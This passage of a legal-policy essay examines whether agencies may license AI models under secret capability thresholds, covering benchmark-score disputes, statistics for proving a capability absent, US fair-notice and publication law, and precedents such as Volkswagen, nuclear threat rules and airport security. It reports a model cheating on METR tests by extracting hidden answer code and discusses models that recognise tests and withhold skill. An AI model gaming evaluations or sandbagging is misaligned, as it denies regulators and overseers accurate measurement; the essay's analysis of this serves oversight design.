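OpenAI had already disputed that 7.8% in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff reviewed some of the model's attempts and saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed both settings. OpenAI could run this experiment because it had the attempts, the harness and a public set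 of games. It wanted a higher score, but a developer that wanted a lower one would need the same materials.

The rule for scoring an attempt can matter even more than the harness. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its tests GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

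- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a statute had set a limit of 24 hours, the model would be under it by the first rule and over it by the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a test of honest software work, but in a test of cyberattack skill it might hide the ability the agency is looking for, because breaking into the files that contain the answers is a kind of attack. The agency would have to choose a rule, and to apply it, someone would have to read the model's attempts. METR was also able to read the model's raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post before publication.

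An agency has no settled standard to adopt. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as only beginning to emerge.

### Proving that a capability is absent

A developer may want to go further than correcting a score and show that its model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. This is much harder than showing that a model can, because one genuine success proves the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the tester used poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity test. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

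A test can also miss harmful behaviour because it is rare. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without giving one (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Kaur (2026) therefore calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs at least 299 clean results to keep the risk of wrongly clearing such a model below 5%. The number rises to about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000, and to about 300,000 for one in 100,000. Catastrophic misuse might depend on behaviour that rare, because an attacker can keep trying.

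These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but a model that recognises the test and withholds the capability will do so on the next thousand prompts too. Kaur also shows that a more searching test can be more informative than a longer one. If a team of testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a rare harm. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody can be sure of them for a real team, so a developer relying on a clean result would have to explain why the testers were likely to find the capability if it existed.

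In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi re-examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had run too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. They propose deciding after each trial whether to continue, which can reach the same confidence with up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is absent.

The same problem affects the 400-item test if the statute concerns general skill. At the usual 5% level, the agency would need about 257 right answers to show that the model's true ability is above 60%. The developer would need 223 or fewer to show that it is below 60%. With 248 right answers, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

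A developer could also accept the score but deny that it shows any danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real attack. A pass is alarming only if success at the proxy makes success at the real attack likely, which may be false even if the first assumption is true. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims where that is safe, and outside experts to review them. An agency that restricts a model because it passed a proxy task also relies on assumptions, and could reasonably be asked to do the same.

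### What a challenger would have to see

Each kind of error calls for different material.

| Possible error | What a challenger must see |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key, as in FrontierMath | The item, the answer key and the reasoning behind the answer |
| Checks that are too strict, as in both SWE-bench audits | The item, the checks, the official solution and transcripts of failed attempts |
| Checks that are too lax, as in SWE-Bench Pro | The item, the checks and the answers that they accepted |
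| Contamination | The items, and access to the model or its training data |
| A harness that distorts the score, as OpenAI alleged of ARC-AGI-3 | The settings, the harness software and some transcripts |
| Disputed treatment of cheating, as with GPT-5.6 Sol | The scoring rule, full transcripts and the score under other rules |
| Too few trials, or a selective choice of them | The sampling plan, meaning how the tester chose the items, how many attempts the model had and when testing stopped |
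| A proxy that doesn't indicate danger | The account of how the harm would happen, and enough of the items to compare with it |

An agency could hand over the sampling plan, the scoring rule and most of the settings without revealing any items. A developer could use these to dispute the choice of harness or the size of the sample, but someone on the developer's side would still have to read the items to find the 30 faulty ones. Transcripts are as awkward to share as the items, but they are the only record of how the model arrived at each answer.

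## How much of a legal standard must be known in advance?

A developer may need to see the test items, settings and transcripts to dispute a score, but it needs less than that to obey the law. Two bodies of American law govern how much it must be told in advance. Courts derive the fair-notice doctrine from the Constitution's guarantee of due process and apply it mainly to penalties. Separate statutes require agencies to publish their rules and to consult the public before making them, whether or not anyone faces a penalty.

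### What counts as fair notice

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*, Justice Kennedy (2012) gave two reasons for the rule against vague laws. People need to know what the law requires so they can act accordingly, and officials need precise guidance to avoid enforcing it arbitrarily. A penalty is therefore invalid if the rule behind it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice, or has so few standards that it encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement.

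Besides the swearing on Fox, the case involved roughly seven seconds of nudity in an ABC police drama. The Commission had fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million for it. The government argued that a 1960 Commission statement had warned broadcasters about nudity. The Court found that statement too isolated and ambiguous to give fair warning, especially since the Commission had once let 30 seconds of nude buttocks pass as "very brief".

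The Commission had not fined Fox, and it promised never to use the broadcasts against the company. Kennedy held that this didn't cure the lack of notice, because the Commission still had the power to count past offences when setting future fines, and its findings could damage Fox's reputation. An agency with a secret threshold would face the same problem if it only promised not to penalize first offenders.

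Courts are more tolerant of vagueness in business regulation. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes, sued before the village took any action against it. The Court upheld the ordinance. It was unclear whether the ordinance covered some items, but it plainly covered at least some of Flipside's stock, and a business that a law clearly covers can't object that the law might be vague for someone else.

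The Court accepted a looser test for economic rules partly because they often have a narrow subject. Businesses also have to plan carefully, so they can be expected to read the relevant law before acting, and they may be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. The case didn't depend on the looser test, though, because the Court found the ordinance clear enough even by the standard for criminal laws.

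These reasons do little to help an agency with a secret threshold. A developer can't look up a number in a classified file or learn it from an agency that refuses to answer. Under *Hoffman Estates*, the agency would have more room to describe a capability in general terms or in technical language that the AI industry understands. The Court accepted the term "roach clip" because its meaning was clear in the trade.

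The test becomes stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or threatens a constitutional right such as free speech. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes this system as relying on "blunt categorizations". An AI licensing law might fall into either category. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think constitutional speech protection probably covers a model's algorithms, but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They call due-process concerns about a government approval system for AI models "negligible", which seems too confident if the system has a secret threshold.

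An agency's reading of its own rules can also create a notice problem. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had cleaned a solvent contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in order to reuse it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules as requiring a different method of disposal and fined the company. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found the EPA's reading permissible but cancelled the fine because a company acting in good faith could not have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements.

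The same thing could happen with the invented 60% statute. Suppose the published method doesn't specify how many attempts a model gets at each task. A developer allows one attempt, measures 51% and releases its model. The agency allows ten attempts, measures 62% and fines the developer. Ten attempts may be the better measure of danger, and the agency could require them from then on, but a court applying the *General Electric* test would probably overturn the fine.

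Fair-notice doctrine mainly limits penalties for past conduct. If the agency reports the 62% result before release and tells the developer to apply for a licence, the developer has notice of what it must do and can avoid a fine by delaying release. The doctrine does little about the money the developer has already spent on the model, so the statutes on publication matter more.

### A broad public rule and a precise secret one

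Suppose one statute openly requires a licence for any model that "can substantially assist a serious cyberattack". An agency acting under a second statute enforces a limit of exactly 60% on a capability test and tells nobody outside the government. The first rule is much more likely to survive in court, even though the second is far more precise.

In *Hoffman Estates* the Supreme Court distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible" standard from one that specifies no standard of conduct at all. A developer can see from an imprecise public rule that a model that writes working attacks on power grids needs a licence and that a model that only translates recipes does not. It can ask the agency about the cases in between, and the agency can publish regulations that reduce the uncertainty.

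The secret 60% threshold gives a developer none of this. Whether its model would score 5% or 95%, the developer can't tell which side of the line it is on. The rule isn't vague in the usual sense, since officials know exactly what they have to prove, but it completely fails to tell people what the law requires. The European Union's highest court faced a similar problem in *Heinrich*, which concerned an unpublished list of articles banned from aircraft cabins.

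A secret number may be slightly better at preventing arbitrary enforcement, because honest officials could apply it as a fixed limit. But if officials raised it to 63% for a favoured company, nobody outside the agency could tell.

An agency might combine the two by enforcing a broad public statute through a secret 60% limit. A court would probably uphold the statute, and might uphold a penalty against a developer whose model was obviously capable of serious attacks. A developer whose model scored 62% would have a stronger defence because, like General Electric, it could read everything the agency had published and still not find the standard the agency was applying.

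### The duty to publish

The Freedom of Information Act, at 5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(1), requires agencies to publish their "substantive rules of general applicability" in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, along with their general policies and interpretations. A rule that requires a licence for every model scoring above 60% on a capability test is clearly a substantive rule that applies generally.

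If an agency doesn't publish such a rule, the rule may not adversely affect anyone who lacks "actual and timely notice" of its terms. That protection is wider than the constitutional one, because having to delay a release and apply for a licence is an adverse effect even without a fine.

The exception for actual notice would matter a great deal if the agency disclosed the threshold to developers but not to the public. Suppose it gave the 60% figure in confidence to five large companies before they began training. Those five could not easily use the lack of publication as a defence, but a sixth company that had not been told could. The agency would have to show that each company it pursued had received the figure.

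The exception requires notice of the rule's terms, so a warning that some classified limit exists wouldn't be enough. It's less clear what "timely" means for an AI model. A developer notified a week before release would have time to obey the rule, but it would need notice before training to plan for it. A court might accept the later notice because the statute restricts release, although the developer would have spent most of its money by then.

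An agency that tells developers about a rule still has a duty to publish it. The exception only lets the agency enforce an unpublished rule against someone who knew about it. People with no model to release can still ask for the rule, as Protect Democracy has done in its lawsuit over the federal AI testing framework.

Section 552(a)(2) covers less formal documents, including final opinions and orders, policy statements, interpretations and staff manuals that affect the public. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Freedom of Information Act*, agencies must generally make these available for inspection. An agency may rely on one against a party only if it has indexed the document and made it available, or if the party had actual and timely notice of it. A scoring manual that tells examiners how to count a partly successful attack could be such a document. If an agency deletes part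 of one, the U.S. Code normally requires it to show readers how much it removed.

The Act exempts information the government has properly classified under an executive order. This exemption applies to the publication duty as well as to public requests, so classifying the 60% threshold could remove the agency's statutory duty to publish it. The government could then argue that the ban on using unpublished rules doesn't apply, because the Act didn't require it to publish this one.

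The argument has two weaknesses. First, information is properly classified only if its disclosure is expected to harm national security, and an attacker would learn very little from a bare figure of 60%. The government might reply that the figure would reveal which capabilities it fears or cannot defend against. Second, and more importantly, no statute can exempt the government from the Constitution. Whatever the Freedom of Information Act permits, fining a developer under a classified limit it had never seen would conflict directly with the reasoning in *Fox*.

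### Exposing the technical basis of a rule

If an agency publishes a rule only once it is final, people can obey it but can't influence it. Section 553 of the same title of the U.S. Code therefore requires an agency to announce most substantive rules while they are still proposals. The agency must invite written comments, consider them and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. It must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

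The agency's announcement may describe the "subjects and issues involved" without including the proposed rule. For example, the agency might announce that it was planning a threshold for cyberattack skill without proposing 60%. Developers could then comment on the idea of a threshold but not on the number.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged the EPA's limits on dust from new cement plants. The EPA had based the limits partly on tests whose details it did not disclose in time for the industry to comment. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sent the limits back to the agency, holding that an agency should not base rules on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

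The same court applied this principle in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), a dispute over rules for carrying internet traffic on power lines, which can interfere with radio. The Federal Communications Commission had relied on studies by its own staff but released them with passages blacked out. The court held that the Commission had to disclose those passages for comment. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, objected in a separate opinion that the *Portland Cement* requirement has no basis in the statute's text. A higher court might therefore narrow it.

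For the 60% rule, the most important data would be whatever convinced the agency that danger begins at 60%. Suppose it had given several AI models to novices and concluded that only models scoring above 60% helped them break into practice networks. Under *Portland Cement*, developers should be able to examine the study's design and results. They might find that the agency had tested only three models, or that one scoring 45% had helped almost as much. The agency could perhaps disclose all this without revealing the test items. But if the study were classified, the 2008 decision would be a weaker guide, because the passages in that case were not classified.

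An agency might try to avoid the procedure by calling its threshold "guidance", but a 2002 decision makes this difficult. LexPlug's *General Electric Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* summarises the case, which concerned an EPA guidance document on assessing the risks of PCB clean-up. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the document was a rule requiring public notice and comment, because its language was mandatory and the agency treated it as binding. Calling a document guidance would therefore matter little if it required every model above 60% to get a licence.

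Technical tests can go through this procedure. When the EPA set out wastewater toxicity tests in published rules, an electricity-industry group and organisations of business and municipal dischargers claimed in court that some of the methods were invalid (Randolph, 2004). They could dispute the methods in detail because they could read them.

Section 553 has exceptions that an AI agency might use:

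- It doesn't apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function.
- An agency may skip notice and comment for good cause, when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.
- An agency need not announce a proposal publicly if it names everyone subject to the rule and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice.

The military exception would cover a rule about AI systems that the armed forces use. It less clearly covers a limit on selling commercial models, even if intelligence officers helped write the test. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that an agency might have to take comments on the ordinary parts of a rule while withholding the military parts. A rule within the exception is still subject to section 552 and the Constitution.

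An agency that cites good cause will probably point to the speed of AI development. Mark and Scher expect ordinary rulemaking to be too slow for the technology. That pace could justify a temporary threshold while the agency takes comments, but it's a poor reason to skip comments entirely. The exception for named parties might suit a rule that applied only to the five companies in the earlier example, but not one that also covered any company that might build a powerful model next year.

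### Withholding a test to prevent gaming

Even if an agency may leave its test items out of the Federal Register, anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. To withhold them, the agency must find an exemption that covers them. If its concern is that developers will train their models to fail the items, one exemption used to fit fairly well.

The Act exempts records that relate solely to an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". For about 30 years, some lower courts read this to include internal material whose release would help people get around the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy relied on this reading to refuse a Washington State resident's request for maps and data about explosives stored at a nearby naval base. The Supreme Court rejected the reading and held that the exemption covers only records about matters such as hiring,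 pay and discipline, even if other internal records could help someone with bad intentions.

After *Milner*, an agency can't withhold 200 test items under this exemption merely because publication would ruin the test. It could instead classify items that would help an attacker, but most classification rules concern harm to national security, not spoiled tests. Another exemption covers law-enforcement techniques whose disclosure might help people evade the law, though a routine licensing test may not count as law enforcement. It would be safest for Congress to make the items confidential in the AI statute itself, since the Act recognises confidentiality that other statutes impose.

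The Act isn't suited to sharing test items with developers alone, either. ACUS's *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, explains that agencies must make a released record publicly available if they expect further requests for it. An agency that wants to show the items only to a developer's experts would have to do so outside the Act, under a duty of confidence.

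### What each layer would require

For the six layers of the hypothetical licensing test, these rules would require much more openness about the standard than about the test items. The table assumes a federal agency and a rule that applies to any developer.

| Layer | Must the agency publish it? | Could it tell developers alone? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | No, although an unpublished duty might bind a developer that knew of it | Very little |
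| Capability | Yes, but a broad description may be enough | Only details that are properly classified | How broad the description can be before it gives no guidance |
| Threshold | Yes, unless it is properly classified | Probably, if it is classified and each developer learns it in time | Whether a score limit is a proper secret, and how early notice must come |
| Test method | Yes, for anything that decides the outcome, such as the number of attempts | Probably, for details such as the exact wording of prompts | Which details change the standard |
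| Test items | Probably not, if a statute or proper classification protects them | Yes, under a duty of confidence | Whether the items are part of the standard |
| Result and reasons | Usually, if they form part of a final order, with exempt passages removed | Yes, for the exempt passages | How much of the evidence the developer must see |

Disclosing a threshold only to developers is harder when the threshold is classified, because many of their employees may lack security clearance. Suppose a company's only cleared employee learns the threshold but may not tell the engineers who decide how to train the model. The agency could claim that the company had actual notice. The company could reply that the notice was unusable because the people who had to obey the rule did not know it. The company's argument seems better if fair notice is meant to let people act on what they know.

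### Are the test items part of the standard?

The best argument for treating the test tasks as part of the standard is that "60%" has no meaning without them. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour uses a unit that exists independently of any police camera, but there is no such unit for cyberattack skill. A score of 60% on easy tasks shows less skill than the same score on hard ones, so whoever chooses the tasks also decides which models need a licence.

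Suppose a model solves 116 of the 200 tasks, or 58%, and may be released without a licence. The agency then replaces 20 hard tasks, of which the model had solved four, with 20 easier ones, of which it solves 14. The model now solves 126 tasks, or 63%, and needs a licence. The statute, the threshold and the published method are unchanged, but the law has become stricter for this model. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 55% instead, it would have had to publish the change and probably take comments on it. A developer can fairly ask why the agency should get the same result in secret by replacing tasks.

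The agency replies that the law regulates an ability and that the test items are only evidence of it. Learner drivers know the syllabus and pass mark of their theory test, and few people would call it unfair to keep the questions secret. Kennedy's distinction in *Fox* between a rule that is unclear about what fact must be proved and a fact that is hard to prove supports this reply. Federal law also treats tests as a way of finding facts. Section 554 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections" from the usual requirements for a formal agency hearing.

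Other technical standards offer only limited guidance here. Publishing the items in an AI capability test in advance would make the standard known, but it would also damage the standard, because a developer could train a model on the answers. Wastewater testing doesn't have this problem, so the EPA can publish its whole method.

On balance the agency's reply is stronger, but only if the statute regulates an ability rather than a score on one particular set of 200 items. The agency also has to publish a description of the kinds of task and their difficulty, choose items that match it, and keep each new version as hard as the last. Replacing 20 tasks then shouldn't change a model's expected score by five points. Otherwise, the items partly determine what the law requires, and the developer's argument becomes much stronger.

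Even a well-made hidden test leaves a developer near the threshold in some doubt about the result. Suppose it builds a 200-item practice test from the published description, with tasks like the official ones in kind and difficulty. If its model scores 58% on the practice test, chance alone would put the official score above 60% about one time in three. To reduce that risk to one in 20, the model would need a practice score of about 52%. With a 2,000-item practice test, the required score would rise only to about 54%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the official test's sample of items.

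The developer would therefore have to stay six to eight points below the legal limit to be reasonably safe. Courts have long worried that unclear laws make people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to, a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in *Hoffman Estates*. An agency could reduce this margin by using a longer official test, or by requiring a licence only when the score is clearly above 60%. The second change would let some models just over the limit operate without a licence, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping the items secret.

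The agency also weakens its case for withholding the test items after the test by calling them evidence. A learner driver who fails the theory test can retake it the next month, but a developer that fails to get a licence may lose a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer will want to answer the evidence against it, which by the agency's own argument is the 200 items.

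## Where have governments enforced secret technical standards before?

American officials have certified airport bomb detectors against classified limits, ranked chemical plants with a formula that their operators could not fully inspect, and kept a passenger off a flight under a directive that he could not read. In Vienna, airport staff ordered a man off an aircraft for carrying tennis racquets, under rules that the European Commission had never published. The resemblance between these cases and a secret AI threshold depends mainly on who could read the standard.

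### A public rule with an unpredictable test

For seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. US law already banned this kind of software, known as a defeat device. Volkswagen avoided detection because the standard test was predictable enough for the software to recognise.

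The EPA responded by making its tests harder to predict. That September, the agency's compliance director warned carmakers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* to expect tests beyond the standard driving cycles (Bunker, 2015). He cited a published regulation that lets the EPA test any vehicle in conditions the vehicle could reasonably meet in normal use, but he didn't list the new cycles. The Associated Press reported that the EPA would add road tests (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

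Carmakers therefore knew the rule and the purpose of the extra tests, but not how the EPA would drive their cars. They could still prepare by driving in many ordinary conditions and checking that the emissions controls stayed on. Bunker told them where to send questions but described no procedure for disputing a result. Once a carmaker knew the conditions of a test, however, it could repeat the drive and measure the exhaust itself.

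A developer that trained its model to recognise a licensing test and hide its skill would be doing much what Volkswagen did. An agency could copy the EPA's response by publicly banning such training and choosing test tasks the developer can't predict.

Unpredictable testing suits a ban on cheating better than a limit on AI capability. An honest carmaker doesn't need to know which driving cycle the regulator will test next, because a car whose emission controls always work doesn't violate the ban on defeat devices. But an honest AI developer's score can depend on which tasks the agency picks, so the developer needs to know roughly what the test contains.

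### Standards that firms could read and the public could not

American nuclear plants must be able to repel a defined kind of attack, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat. The public regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, describes the attackers in general terms, and protected guidance gives plant operators the details. The first version, in 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information. The NRC added a vehicle bomb in 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In 2002 and 2003, it responded to the September 2001 attacks by ordering operators to make many more security improvements, but it did not publish the orders.

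The operators could read their requirements, and the industry could dispute whether they were reasonable. In 1994 the industry claimed that an older rule excused it from defending against enemies of the United States. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than defending against missiles, and it rejected the argument again in 2007.

Outsiders had less information, but they still had some success. The advocacy group Public Citizen and a Californian organisation, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued the NRC for revising the threat rule without the proper procedure. The lawsuit ended when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking. Another group petitioned for steel shields around reactors to stop aircraft, and the attorneys general of seven states wrote in support. They could all argue that the rule should cover attacks from the air without knowing its secret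 details.

The final 2007 rule covered teams of attackers willing to die, bombs carried by boat, and cyberattacks, but not attacks from the air. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again, and New York State brought its own challenge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

The NRC had deliberately left the limits of the threat rule undefined to keep its flexibility. It explained in 2007 that the rule covered attacks that a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The Ninth Circuit accepted this because anyone could work out the principle from the rule's history. An agency with a secret 60% threshold could not rely on that reasoning, because a developer could not work out the number from its rule's history.

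The challengers also objected that the NRC had relied on information the public could not see, but all three judges rejected this objection. The Atomic Energy Act specifically lets the NRC withhold security information, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished cases in which an agency had withheld ordinary factual material. An AI agency would therefore have a stronger position if Congress had expressly authorised it to keep its test data confidential. Without such a statute, a developer could more easily rely on the *Portland Cement* principle that an agency must disclose the critical data behind a rule.

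Judge Sidney Thomas agreed about the secrecy but dissented on aircraft. The NRC said its detailed studies of particular plants confirmed that a crash was unlikely to damage a reactor core and release harmful radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that every study in the court record, including some the NRC had commissioned, found that some plants might not withstand a large aircraft crash. In one, Argonne National Laboratory warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The NRC may have had better evidence, but the public could not compare its studies with those in the record.

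The test for airport bomb detectors is closer to an AI capability test, because officials measure what a machine can do and use a secret threshold to decide whether it passes. The Transportation Security Administration's *Criteria for Certification of Explosives Trace Detection Systems* (2002) explains how the agency certifies machines that look for tiny residues of explosives on baggage. This public notice required a machine to process at least 180 samples an hour when no alarm sounded and to have a very high probability of detecting each category of explosive. It left out which explosives counted, how small a trace the machine had to find, the minimum detection rates and the maximum rate of nuisance alarms.

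A manufacturer could request the complete criteria if it had a security clearance and a genuine need for them. TSA offered a version without the classified parts to people authorized to see only its other sensitive information. It would also supply up to 100 sample test articles for manufacturers to try out their machines at an airport. A machine had to process more than 4,000 bags before the official laboratory test, and TSA then tried it on at least 1,000 passengers' bags. The manufacturer paid for all the testing.

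The notice describes no appeal for a manufacturer whose machine fails. But a manufacturer with the full criteria could compare its own measurements with the limits to find where the machine fell short. It would know much more about the failure than a developer that received only a score of 62%.

The public had to depend on auditors to find out how well the system worked. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the larger scanners that airports use for checked baggage. Some were still set to 1998 requirements because TSA had not activated or installed what they needed to meet the 2005 ones. TSA also had trouble collecting the explosives data manufacturers needed to meet its 2010 requirements, partly because some of the explosives were so dangerous. Even manufacturers that were allowed to read a secret standard could lack the data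 they needed to meet it.

### Standards hidden from those who had to obey them

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began ranking chemical plants by the harm that terrorists could do with their chemicals. It published a list of 322 chemicals with a quantity for each, and a plant that held at least that much of any one had to report to DHS. This first trigger was as easy to check as a limit on training compute.

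DHS then calculated a risk score but did not give plants its full scoring method. It used three models, in which terrorists released a chemical at the plant, stole it for use elsewhere, or mixed it with water to make a toxic gas. The score determined whether the plant was high-risk and which of four tiers it belonged to. A high-risk plant had to assess its vulnerabilities and submit a security plan for approval and inspection.

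*CFATS Risk Assessment* (2013), a post on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, discusses congressional testimony by Dow Chemical's security chief, who also represented the American Chemistry Council. He said some of the council's members had questioned their risk tiers. A plant could submit new information about its chemicals, and DHS promised to give reasons when it changed an existing tier. But a plant that couldn't recalculate its own score would struggle to show that the method was wrong.

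The method did have serious faults. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) found that DHS had placed about 3,500 plants in tiers using a score based mainly on human casualties. DHS left out economic damage, although its own regulation called for including it, and did not consider how vulnerable each plant was. In late 2012, DHS also discovered that it had ignored population density near about 150 plants in places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. GAO recommended a more complete method followed by an independent peer review, and DHS agreed.

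The revised method changed most plants' tiers. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported DHS's results from a sample of 8,000 new submissions:

- 51% moved from one tier to another
- 35% stayed in the same tier
- 5% entered the system and 5% left it
- the remaining 4% were unexplained

The percentages probably describe only plants that had a tier under the old or the new method, because GAO had counted only about 3,500 tiered plants in 2013. Some plants may have changed tier because they changed the chemicals they held, not because the old tier was wrong. But the results suggest that a plant's legal duties depended heavily on choices in a method that the plant's operators could not fully inspect. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the new method addressed its earlier recommendations and most of the peer reviewers' findings.

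Airline passengers have also faced rules they could not read. On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore tried to fly to the Washington area from Oakland, and then from San Francisco, without showing identification. Airline staff told him he could show it or accept a more thorough search. He refused both and could not fly. Staff gave him different answers about whether the government or the airline required identification. One eventually told him that the rule was in government security directives, which changed as often as weekly and which he was not allowed to see.

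In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), Gilmore argued that the government had penalised him under a secret and therefore vague law. The Ninth Circuit made the government hand over the directive under seal, read it without showing it to him, and ruled against him. It found that the policy carried no criminal penalty, that staff and a sign at the airport had told him how to comply, and that the directive gave airport staff clear instructions. Gilmore petitioned the Supreme Court unsuccessfully, asking why a directive that applied to millions of people had to remain secret when the government had already acknowledged what it required.

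An AI agency might cite this case to defend a secret threshold, but it would be weak support. Gilmore had not seen the directive's text, but he knew what he had to do. A developer would be in a similar position if the agency disclosed the 60% limit and the kind of test, and withheld only an internal manual. If the agency also withheld the limit, the developer would know much less than Gilmore did. Gilmore could also have complied within minutes at the airport, whereas a developer may have to decide how to train a model months before the test.

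The European Union's highest court dealt with another airport rule very differently. On 25 September 2005, security staff in Vienna stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He took them aboard anyway, and staff ordered him off the aircraft. A published regulation of 2002 banned baseball clubs "or similar instruments", but it was unclear whether that included tennis racquets. The European Commission had adopted more detailed measures in 2003, but put them in an annex that it never published.

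Heinrich went to an Austrian tribunal, which asked the European Court of Justice whether unpublished rules could bind anyone. *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009), the court's press release on the judgment, reports that the unpublished annex had no binding force insofar as it was meant to impose obligations on individuals. Because the annex was unpublished, the judges would not say whether it had changed the list of banned items.

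In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the European Court of Justice did not condemn all secrecy in aviation security. The judgment records that the 2002 regulation provided for secrecy about performance criteria and acceptance tests for security equipment, which officials could share only with interested parties who needed to know. The list of banned items was in none of the secret categories, so the Commission had no legal basis for hiding changes to it. The regulation therefore treated technical tests of equipment differently from rules that passengers had to obey. The case did not involve an equipment maker, so the Court did not decide what such a company must be told.

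Eleanor Sharpston, an adviser to the Court, had recommended going further and treating the 2003 regulation as if it had never existed. Her non-binding opinion appears in the European Court of Justice's *Advocate General Sharpston Suggests That the Implementing Regulation on Aviation Security* (2008). She argued that lawmakers could escape the duty to publish a law if they could move its substance into a secret annex. A statute that required licenses for dangerous AI models but set the threshold in a classified annex would raise the same concern. Sharpston also noted that the Commission had described some of the banned items in a press release, which made its case for secrecy hard to believe.

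The American court asked whether Gilmore actually knew how to comply, while the European Court asked whether officials had formally published the rule. An agency that privately disclosed a threshold to every developer might satisfy the American test but would probably fail the European one, at least if the threshold were part of an EU regulation.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The table matches the secret part of each standard with the nearest layer of the invented AI licensing test.

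| Standard | Secret part | Who could read it | Nearest layer of the AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra emissions tests | The driving conditions of the next test | The EPA | Test items |
| Nuclear threat rule | Details of the attack | The NRC and plant operators | Threshold |
| Explosives trace detectors | Substances, amounts and detection rates | TSA and cleared manufacturers | Threshold and part of the method |
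| Chemical plant tiers | The full scoring method | DHS and its outside reviewers | Test method |
| US identification directive | The text, though staff told passengers what to do | Officials, airline security staff and the court | Wording of the legal duty |
| EU list of banned cabin items | Any changes to the published list | European and national officials | Legal duty |

The bomb detectors offer the most useful model for sharing a secret threshold, but a manufacturer can check a physical measurement by repeating it, an advantage that AI tests lack. Suppose the secret standard requires a machine to find 85% of traces of a certain explosive, and the machine finds 45 out of 50, or 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The manufacturer can prepare 500 more identical traces. If the machine finds 450 of them, the interval narrows to between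 87% and 92%, which is good evidence that the machine meets the standard.

A developer can't settle a dispute about cyberattack skill this way. Running the same 200 tasks ten times would only give a more precise score on those tasks. An explosive has the same chemical composition whichever laboratory tests it, but two competent agencies could choose very different tasks to represent "cyberattack skill". The capability may have no precise meaning apart from those choices.

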